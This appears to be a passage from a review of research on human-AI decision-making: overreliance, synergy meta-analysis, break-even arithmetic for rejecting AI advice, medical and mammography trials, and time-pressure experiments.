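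Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Of the three forcing designs, one made participants click a button to see the advice, one had them answer before seeing it and then let them revise, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants worked without AI. The table shows averages for each group of designs, with ratings from 1 to 5.

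| Measure | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient, when the AI was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
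| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | Not applicable | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. Participants must therefore have done about five points worse on the meals where the AI was right. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that the forcing designs also led people to reject some good advice. A measure of overreliance therefore can't stand in for accuracy either.

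Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence is mixed. Of the four ratings, only complexity was significantly worse for the forcing designs as a group. The broader claim rests on correlations between ratings and performance. Participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. That could happen even if the design had no effect on the ratings, because trusting people follow an AI more often.

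The trade-off is clearer among the half of participants who most enjoy effortful thinking. They rated the forcing designs significantly lower for trust (3.56 versus 3.89) and for wanting to use the system (3.44 versus 3.75). They were also the only group whose complete answers improved significantly when the AI was wrong. The other half's ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design.

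These losses all concern the tool. The only question about the work itself was how difficult the task was, and the average answers were almost identical for ordinary and forcing designs. A researcher who used the system ratings to measure task satisfaction would have reported a loss in satisfaction that doesn't appear in the answers about the task.

Participants who found the task harder were better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but worse when the AI was right. The overall relationship between effort and accuracy in such an experiment could therefore depend on how often the researchers make the AI fail.

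The team didn't report how long the decisions took. The waiting design alone adds six and a half minutes to a set of 13 meals, which is a lot of extra time if it doesn't make the decisions more accurate overall.

Decisions can improve without taking longer or lowering users' approval. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan experiment, participants decided more accurately and faster using the simple signal with the 50% cut-off than using the exact probability, and most didn't want the probability. The experiment comes close to covering all three outcomes, but its only evidence on satisfaction is participants' preferences about the tool.

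### Asking people how well and how fast they worked

To save effort, a researcher could also ask participants about their performance instead of measuring it. Hornbæk and Law found six studies that compared people's assessments of their own results with the actual results. The correlations averaged 0.22 and ranged from −0.23 to 0.80. For time, the average correlation across five studies was 0.30, and it was negative in two of them.

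Neither average was distinguishable from zero. With so few studies and such varied results, the true relationship could still be moderate, so people may have some idea how they did, but a researcher can't rely on their answers. Green and Chen's finding that participants could not effectively judge their own accuracy supports the same conclusion for decisions with AI advice.

The result for time is harder to interpret, because some of the questions asked how satisfied people were with the time they took. Someone may know that a task took ten minutes and be happy with that. To find out whether AI advice distorts people's sense of time, a researcher would have to ask them to estimate how long they spent and compare their estimates with the measured time.

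## When does an AI alone decide better than a person with AI advice?

In the invented bank example, the AI alone decided 85 of 100 loan applications correctly, and neither team of officer and AI matched it. Real experiments often have the same result. An AI alone tends to do better than the team when it is more accurate than the unaided person and the person can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. When the unaided person is more accurate than the AI, the team does better than both on average.

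### The 2024 meta-analysis

The main evidence for this pattern comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found. These papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several displays or used several measures.

The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages, divided by how much individual results typically vary:

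g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / pooled standard deviation

J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9)

The pooled standard deviation measures the spread of scores within the two groups. N is the total number of people in both groups, and J shrinks the result slightly because differences tend to come out too large in small samples. Suppose a team averages 82% correct, the baseline averages 85%, the standard deviation is 10 points and N is 50. J is then 0.98, and g is 0.98 × (82 − 85) / 10, or about −0.3. Researchers conventionally call a g of about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whatever its sign.

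| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against the better of person and AI (synergy) | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the person alone (augmentation) | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the AI alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks, such as writing | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
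| Synergy where the AI is better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy where the person is better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

The AI clearly helped people. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But on average, the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

On average, teams did slightly better than the AI alone, although the interval includes zero. The difference varied with which partner was better alone. The person was better in 121 of the 370 comparisons, and in those the teams beat the AI by 2.20. Where the AI was better, teams trailed it by 0.53.

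Simple counts show a similar pattern. In 315 of the comparisons, researchers measured accuracy in a decision task. The human-AI team scored higher than the AI alone in 165 of these and lower in 150. It scored higher than both the person alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44%.

The baseline for synergy is also a little too high. Each experiment used the average of either the person or the AI, whichever was higher, and chance will sometimes have raised that average. A bank that has to choose between an officer and an AI in advance may pick the worse one.

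### Why the average says little about any one task

Vaccaro and colleagues calculated an I² of 97.7% for synergy, which means that nearly all of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments and conditions rather than sampling error. They estimated the variance of the true effects at 1.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are positive even though the average is negative.

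Synergy depended partly on the kind of answer people gave. It averaged −0.53 when they made a yes-or-no choice, −0.81 when they gave a number, and 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they chose among several categories. The overall average of −0.23 is therefore probably too optimistic for yes-or-no choices such as approving a loan or granting bail.

Synergy was also lower when participants worked from numbers (−1.08) than when they worked from images (0.07). This may be because people are good at recognizing things in pictures but poor at weighing columns of figures, which statistical models do well. The tasks differ in many other ways, though, so we can't be sure this is why.

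The gain of 0.19 for creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a text or making an image includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

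Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to synergy, though researchers have studied both heavily. Synergy was −0.25 when people saw an explanation and −0.21 when they didn't.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept as a limitation that these are mostly laboratory tasks, chosen by researchers for convenience. This affects the overall average most, because the AI alone did better than the person alone in two thirds of the comparisons, and that proportion depends on which tasks researchers picked. With more tasks that suit people, the average would have been higher. The limitation matters less for the results split by whether the person or the AI was better alone.

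The usual tests showed no sign of publication bias for synergy, but they did suggest that researchers were more likely to publish results in which the AI helped people. The augmentation figure of 0.64 may therefore be too high.

Average synergy rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of progress. It could also mean that researchers had switched to different tasks.

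### Fake reviews and birds

In one study described by Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI alone did better than people with AI advice on one task but worse on another. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with AI advice 69%. When people identified birds in photos, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with AI advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

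The original experiment, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), complicates this. In it, 225 crowdworkers each labeled 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI and planned its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one difficult group and one of five from another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%, but the researchers told participants it was 90%.

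Some participants also saw a warning on the difficult items, such as a note that the AI was only 20% accurate for that type of review. The 69% and 90% appear to come from these participants, because Cabrera and colleagues report that they led the unaided groups by about the right amount. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not significantly outperform unaided ones in either task, and they did worse than unaided ones on one pair of similar woodpeckers. Even people who were good at identifying birds followed the AI's bad advice until they saw warnings about where it failed.

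A third task, sorting satellite images, also fits the hypothesis poorly. People alone were correct about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, but neither version of the AI's help improved their accuracy significantly. Cabrera and colleagues think there was too little room for improvement.

In the review task, participants could have used the warnings to beat the AI easily. A review is either real or fake, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on the ordinary reviews and reversed it on the difficult ones would have scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%, but the participants scored 69%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to overrule it.

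### How often does a person have to catch the AI's mistakes?

When a decision has two options, a person who gets advice can change the result only by rejecting it, which gains a correct decision if the advice was wrong and loses one if it was right. In the bank example, the AI is right on 85 applications and wrong on 15. If the officer in Team A rejects four of the wrong recommendations and seven of the right ones, the team gets 85 + 4 − 7 = 82 applications right, which is its score in the example. The officer is about three times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation (27%) as a right one (8%), but the team still gets fewer applications right than the AI alone.

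The general rule needs three quantities. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of right advice that the person rejects, and q the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. Then:

team accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)q

The first term covers the right advice that the person accepts, and the second covers the wrong advice that the person rejects. The AI alone scores a. Subtracting a from the team's accuracy leaves (1 − a)q − ar, so the team beats the AI only if:

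(1 − a)q > ar

Suppose the AI is 90% accurate and the person rejects 5% of its correct advice. Those rejections make 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of all decisions wrong, or 4.5 in 100. Only 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong to begin with, so the person has to reject more than 45% of those for the team to be more accurate than the AI alone. If the person rejects 30% of them, the team's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885, or 88.5%, which is lower than the AI's 90%.

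The requirement rises steeply with the AI's accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | How many times likelier the person must be to reject wrong advice than right advice | Wrong advice the person must reject, after rejecting 5% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | More than 1.5 | More than 7.5% |
| 75% | More than 3 | More than 15% |
| 90% | More than 9 | More than 45% |
| 95% | More than 19 | More than 95% |
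| 99% | More than 99 | Impossible |

If an AI is 99% accurate, a person who rejects just over 1% of its correct advice can't be more accurate than the AI alone, even if they catch every mistake. So as AI systems improve at a task, checking each recommendation is less likely to improve decisions, unless people also get better at spotting errors.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how often a person must accept an AI's recommendations to have any chance of being more accurate than the AI alone. They must accept more than 40% if the AI is 70% accurate, and more than 80% if it is 90% accurate. Accepting that many doesn't guarantee better decisions, because accuracy also depends on which recommendations the person rejects. Someone who accepts 90 of 100 recommendations from a 90% accurate AI could be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. If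 they reject ten at random, they will be right 82% of the time on average.

The rule also helps explain why it matters who is better alone. A person who is more accurate than the AI can beat it by ignoring its advice, while a less accurate person has to pick out the AI's mistakes. For the team to also beat the more accurate person working alone, that person has to accept advice mainly when it is right, and the average gain of 0.46 suggests that many people did.

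With more than two options, the requirement is stricter, because someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on the carbohydrates in meals, participants who immediately saw the AI's advice avoided its wrong ingredient 36% of the time but found the right one only 8% of the time. So q in the rule must be the share of wrong advice that the person replaces with the right answer.

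### How a less accurate person can still help

A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on its decisions if the person is more accurate on some cases and there is a way to identify those cases.

Suppose an AI is 90% accurate across 100 cases. It is confident about 80 of them and gets 98% of those right, but it is unsure about the other 20 and gets only 58% of those right. A person who is right 75% of the time on every kind of case would do worse than the AI overall. But if the AI decides the 80 confident cases and the person decides the rest, together they can expect 78.4 + 15 = 93.4 correct decisions. If the AI were equally confident about all 100 cases, nobody would know which ones to hand over, and the person couldn't help.

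Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. They paired people with image classifiers and used a statistical rule to choose the answer from whichever partner was more likely to be correct. They showed that a less accurate AI can be a better partner than a more accurate one if its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. They also cited earlier work that found the two partners must be fairly close in accuracy for the pair to outperform each of them working alone.

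In their study a formula combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the AI. That avoids the hardest part of the usual arrangement. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis split the work in advance in a comparable way, and in two of them the team won:

- Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to predict how well a person would do on each one. It kept the images on which it expected to be more reliable and passed on the rest. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
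- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists correct the information that an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 87% for the AI and 75% for the therapists.
- Lai and colleagues had people edit summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone.

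The average synergy in these experiments was 0.22, but the interval was −0.42 to 0.87. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work is better, although the idea follows naturally from the arithmetic.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

A person can only learn when to reject advice by finding out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that most participants had no chance to find this out. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

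Synergy averaged 0.12 in the comparisons with this feedback and −0.17 in those without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. The contrast was stronger where participants also saw explanations, where synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations might help mainly when people can check whether convincing explanations tend to come with right answers.

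Berger and colleagues rightly call these results tentative. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the papers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the papers with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the results.

Still, an average over a short session can hide learning. Among participants who saw warnings in Cabrera and colleagues' review task, accuracy averaged 69% and rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each review. If the rise was linear, accuracy went from about 60% on the first review to about 78% on the last, which is above the AI's 73%. This estimate is rough because the group had only about 25 people, but participants may have begun to improve on the AI's accuracy only late in the experiment.

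But learning doesn't necessarily lead to synergy. In three studies with enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to agree with the better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Someone who comes to accept all of the AI's advice will only match its performance. To do better, they have to learn which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

People can also learn bad habits. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe some people who come to accept advice without checking it and others who see so many alerts that they start to ignore them. In terms of the break-even rule, the first group rejects wrong advice less often, and the second rejects correct advice more often. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how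 people adapt over repeated use.

Learning is hard in many jobs because feedback can arrive years later, as it does with loans, or never. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. An experiment with immediate feedback may therefore overstate how well people would decide with AI advice at work.

### Physicians with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use the language model GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the suggested next steps.

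Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the researchers estimated the effect of GPT-4 at two percentage points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated advantage over physicians without AI was 16 percentage points (interval 2 to 30).

This experiment differed from the ones behind the break-even rule because the physicians didn't see the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%. They typed their own questions into the chatbot, while the AI-only condition used a prompt the researchers had carefully developed. The advice the physicians received may therefore have been considerably worse than the AI-only answers.

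The trial can't show how much of the gap this explains. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissing correct suggestions as possible reasons, but notes that the researchers tested none of them. The remedy depends on the cause. If the prompts were poor, the hospital needs to improve the advice physicians receive. If physicians rejected good suggestions, better advice would make little difference until they were more willing to accept it.

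The AI-only result also depended on clinicians, who had examined the patients and summarized the relevant facts before GPT-4 was given the cases. Goh and colleagues warn that their results don't justify using a language model for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

Results with GPT-4, now an old model, varied from task to task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked on five cases about how to manage a patient's care. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. This augmentation shows that the near-zero effect in the diagnosis trial doesn't hold for all medical reasoning.

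Less experienced people may gain much more from AI advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomized 68 medical students to work with or without a language model. Students with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it.

Patients also consult chatbots directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined this in a preregistered randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. A patient has to decide what to tell the model, and usually knows less medicine than a physician, which makes a bad answer harder to recognize. A model's score on cases that clinicians have written up may therefore poorly predict how well patients will do with it.

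### A judge with risk scores

An experiment with a judge produced a different ranking from the trial with physicians. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a judge who decided whether to require defendants to pay cash bail before release. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a computed risk assessment. They found that the assessment didn't improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate.

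Ben-Michael and colleagues scored each decision by comparing it with what the defendant would do under a baseline decision, such as release without cash bail. That behavior is unknown for defendants who got a stricter decision, so the team developed a method for comparing the judge, the algorithm and the combination using as few assumptions as possible. This makes the study more relevant to real courts than experiments that include only released defendants.

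Here the person was better than the AI, but the AI's advice didn't help. The meta-analysis would lead us to expect a gain, so being better than the AI isn't enough for a person to benefit from its advice. One possible reason is that the judge seldom changed a decision because of the score, in which case the advice couldn't do much to improve or worsen the results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

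The trial has two important limits. It involved only one judge, and other judges may respond differently. That judge decided cases both with and without the score, so experience with the score could have influenced the decisions made without it. Wang and Baiocchi show that such influence can bias the estimated effect of the advice. An earlier analysis of the same trial looked for this influence and found none, though the test may have been too weak to detect it.

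### What the AI-only baseline adds

The AI-only baseline in the diagnosis trial showed that GPT-4 could produce much better answers than the physicians ended up with. Without that baseline, GPT-4 would have appeared to have little to offer on these cases. The same comparison in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment shows that participants scored 18 percentage points below the simulated AI, even with the designs for making people think.

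People can do much better with an AI than without one and still do worse than the AI alone. The medical students did far better with a language model than without one, but they might have done better still by copying its first answer. We would need the model's own score on the same cases to find out. In the meta-analysis, augmentation was larger in experiments where the AI alone was better than the person alone (0.74) than in those where the person was better (0.40), even though the team fell short of the AI in the first group.

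Augmentation compares a person's accuracy with AI advice to their accuracy alone, so it can't show that the person contributes anything. An officer who accepts every recommendation from an 85% accurate AI will be right 85% of the time. If the officer would have been right 75% of the time alone, augmentation is ten percentage points, even though the officer has stopped making decisions.

The AI-only score also has weaknesses, because it can depend on human work, as it did in the diagnosis trial, and it applies only to cases like those in the test. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a person may be worth including just to catch rare mistakes with very serious consequences.

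Where a person has to make the final decision, augmentation remains the relevant test, and Team A passes it with 82 correct decisions. The AI's 85 is still useful because it shows that the officer rejects too much good advice for the number of errors caught. The bank can then count both kinds of rejection, which here are seven right recommendations and four wrong ones. It could look for a display that helps the officer recognize sound advice or, if the rules allow it, send the officer only the applications on which the AI is least reliable.

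## When do the time and cost of collaboration matter?

No team that includes a person will be faster than the AI alone, which Lai and colleagues call "trivially better" on efficiency. A team's speed is therefore worth measuring only where a person has to take part, whether for legal reasons, for safety or because the person improves the decisions. In those cases, the useful comparison is between the team and the person alone, or between two ways of working with the AI.

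The value of saving time also depends on the work. When there are many cases and few experts, an expert can spend a saved minute on the next case. In an emergency, delay makes a decision worse. Saving a minute has almost no value for a decision that comes up a few times a year and has large consequences.

### Many cases and few experts

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Most mammograms show no cancer, and many countries are short of radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish experiment that tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' workload.

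The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks over suspicious areas after reading the image without them.

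The table combines these results with the final ones from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
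| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (interval 9% to 51%). The 48,444 readings saved equal almost ten years of screening work for a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year. Most of the radiologists read more than that.

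A saving like this could lead radiologists to miss some cancers. A radiologist who knows that the AI rates an image as low risk may look at it less carefully, and the extra cancers found in other images would not reveal that. Cancers that appear between screenings might, so the researchers made the rate of these cancers the trial's main outcome. They had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with an interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The results therefore rule out an increase of more than 20% but don't establish a decrease.

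The time saved came from dropping second readings, and there is little evidence that AI makes each reading faster. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which AI support made radiologists slightly more accurate but barely changed their reading time (146 seconds versus 149).

How much AI saves depends on how much expert time the old procedure used. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study in which AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8%. Only one radiologist reads each image in that programme, so AI could not save time by replacing a second reading. Denmark's national programme uses double reading, and AI reduced radiologists' workload there by 33.5%, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

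A programme could save even more time by removing radiologists. In another trial in the *Ten Years* review, AI alone was not meaningfully worse at finding cancers than the usual two radiologists. But radiologists also prevent false alarms. In MASAI, the AI gave 7.2% of the mammograms its top score of 10, while radiologists called back only 2.1% of the women. A clinic that called back everyone with that score would have had to test more than three times as many women. It could set a higher cut-off, but then it would miss some of the cancers.

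Saved readings help patients only if radiologists do something useful with the time. In a statement quoted by the health-care outlet AJMC, Gommers said radiologists could turn to other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. Hernström and colleagues didn't measure waiting times, and they note that the value of the saving also depends on what the AI costs.

### Decisions against the clock

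A slow medical decision delays care for the next patient when experts are scarce, and in an emergency it can also harm the current patient. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested how a deadline changes the way people use AI advice.

Participants prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and a list of rules, and the participant had to work out which medicine fitted best. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70.

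In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned red if they went over 60 seconds, but nothing else happened. In the table, overreliance is how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best one.

| Arrangement | Average score, without and with timers | Seconds per alien, without and with timers | Overreliance, without and with timers |
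|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | Not applicable |
| Advice at once | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Without timers, the two forms of advice took about the same time. With timers, immediate advice was 14 seconds faster per alien, and the scores still did not differ significantly. An emergency department that chose between these designs based on an experiment without timers would have missed the difference in speed.

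The timers also lowered scores the most for people without AI, whose average fell by 15 points out of 100, compared with three for people who had advice. The group without AI was half as large as the others, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

AI advice can be worth the extra time it takes. With timers, people who answered first and then saw the advice took 11 seconds longer per alien than people without AI, but they scored 0.76 compared with 0.51. They earned about 0.83 points per minute, compared with 0.70 for people working alone.

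Whether immediate advice is the better design under time pressure depends on how much harm a delay does. If we take the scores at face value and assume that a correct treatment loses its benefit at a steady rate, immediate advice is better only when the loss is more than about 10% per minute. Some emergencies are that urgent, but loan applications aren't.

The importance of time also depends on the consequences of mistakes. At these speeds, someone with immediate advice would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn 22 points, while someone who answers before seeing the advice would treat 22 and earn 17. But the faster person would also lose about eight points to poor prescriptions, compared with five for the slower person. If wrong treatments do harm, immediate advice would lead to more patients being harmed as well as more being helped.

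Swaroop and colleagues found a possible way to keep some of the accuracy of answering first and some of the speed of immediate advice. Among participants who saw a random mix of designs with the timers running, they compared the half who overrelied on the AI more with the half who overrelied less. On hard puzzles, the more overreliant half scored 55% with immediate advice and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice. A system could therefore delay its advice only for the people and cases that benefit. The team did this analysis after the fact, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

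The participants were laypeople solving puzzles with all the information on the screen, and the aliens in the puzzles did not get sicker while they waited. A doctor has knowledge that might make bad advice easier to spot. The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on when people face it. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work in which Cao and colleagues gave people less time at different stages. Less time for the first answer did not consistently make people rely on the AI more, and less time to reconsider after the advice usually made them rely on it less.

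### Rare decisions with large consequences

Suppose the bank also makes ten loans a year of $50 million each, and an AI saves its officers two hours on each one, or 20 hours a year. A single bad loan could cost the bank far more than those hours are worth, so it should choose the arrangement that leads to the best decisions and consider time only when two arrangements are equally good. Lai and colleagues leave open what role efficiency should play when a person and an AI have to work together.

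The time people wait for a decision can matter more than the time the decision-maker spends on it. It matters little whether a judge spends ten minutes or twenty on a bail decision, but a week's delay in the hearing matters a lot to the defendant. For a decision like this, a researcher should record how long people wait for the result, which a timer on the judge's screen won't measure.

The same job can also include both routine work and weighty decisions. In MASAI, radiologists could refer a difficult mammogram to a consensus meeting, where two of them looked at it again. They did this for 3.8% of the women with AI support and 3.7% without it. The AI-supported procedure saved time on images that probably didn't need a second look, while difficult ones still got extra time.

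### When a fast decision is a bad sign

The quickest way to use advice is to accept it without checking. A drop in decision time can therefore mean either that the AI has made the work easier or that people have stopped checking its advice.

Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied more also answered faster. The strength of this link is unclear because the reported correlation of −0.04 for about 136 people is inconsistent with the reported p-value of 0.0008. Among people who got immediate advice, those under time pressure answered 35 seconds faster than those without timers, and their overreliance was 18 percentage points higher.

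Their average score barely fell, so the problem is easy to miss. The AI failed to give the best answer for 40% of the aliens, so the extra overreliance affected only about seven cases in 100, and an acceptable medicine still earned half a point. If the AI had made more mistakes or worse ones, the same overreliance would have lowered the score more. A bank that measured only time and accuracy could conclude that its officers had become more efficient, and not notice the overreliance until the AI started to make more errors.

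It helps to record decision times separately for good and bad advice. An officer who checks recommendations effectively should accept the sound ones quickly and slow down when something looks wrong, while one who accepts everything will be equally quick on both.

But slowing down doesn't prove that the officer has caught the error. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which people labelling clinical notes spent longer on the cases where the AI was wrong and still did worse on them. So a researcher also needs to measure the share of wrong advice that people reject.

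### Which average to use

Decision times are usually skewed. Most decisions take about a minute, but a few take ten because the case is hard or the person is interrupted. A few long times can dominate the mean, so researchers often report the median or the geometric mean, which they calculate by averaging the logs of the times and converting the result back. Using logs reduces the influence of very long times and lets researchers express differences as percentages.

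The choice can reverse the result. In the invented data below, an AI speeds up an officer's work on nine easy applications but slows her down on a hard one, because she has to work out why the AI disagrees with her.

| Measure (invented data) | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine easy applications | 60 seconds each | 45 seconds each | −25% |
| One hard application | 660 seconds | 900 seconds | +36% |
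| Median | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | −25% |
| Geometric mean | 76 seconds | 61 seconds | −20% |
| Mean | 120 seconds | 130.5 seconds | +9% |

The median and geometric mean times are both lower with the AI, yet the officer spends longer on the ten applications in total. To work out how many officers it needs, the bank should use the mean, because multiplying it by the number of cases gives the total hours. The median better describes a typical decision. It is also the safer choice for comparing designs if the long times come from interruptions rather than hard cases.

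Researchers can also remove extreme times before analysis. Swaroop and colleagues excluded people who spent under three seconds on at least three puzzles, or who took far longer on one puzzle than on the rest. This is sensible for an online experiment, where some participants click through without reading. But someone who accepts every recommendation in two seconds is also an extreme case of overreliance. Strict exclusions could therefore make people look more careful than they are, so researchers should report how many people they removed from each group. Swaroop and colleagues removed only 12 people from the main experiment for these reasons, too few to change much.

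### Practice and pay

People get faster as they learn a task. If everyone works without AI first and with it second, the time saved through practice looks like an effect of the AI. Researchers usually deal with this by varying the order or giving each person only one condition.

People can carry habits from one condition into the next even when the order of conditions varies. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people work in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. Those who started without timers sped up when the timers appeared and stayed fast after the timers disappeared. The results from the blocks without timers therefore partly reflected the behaviour of people who had already learned to hurry. To avoid this, the team had each person in the second experiment work only with timers or only without them.

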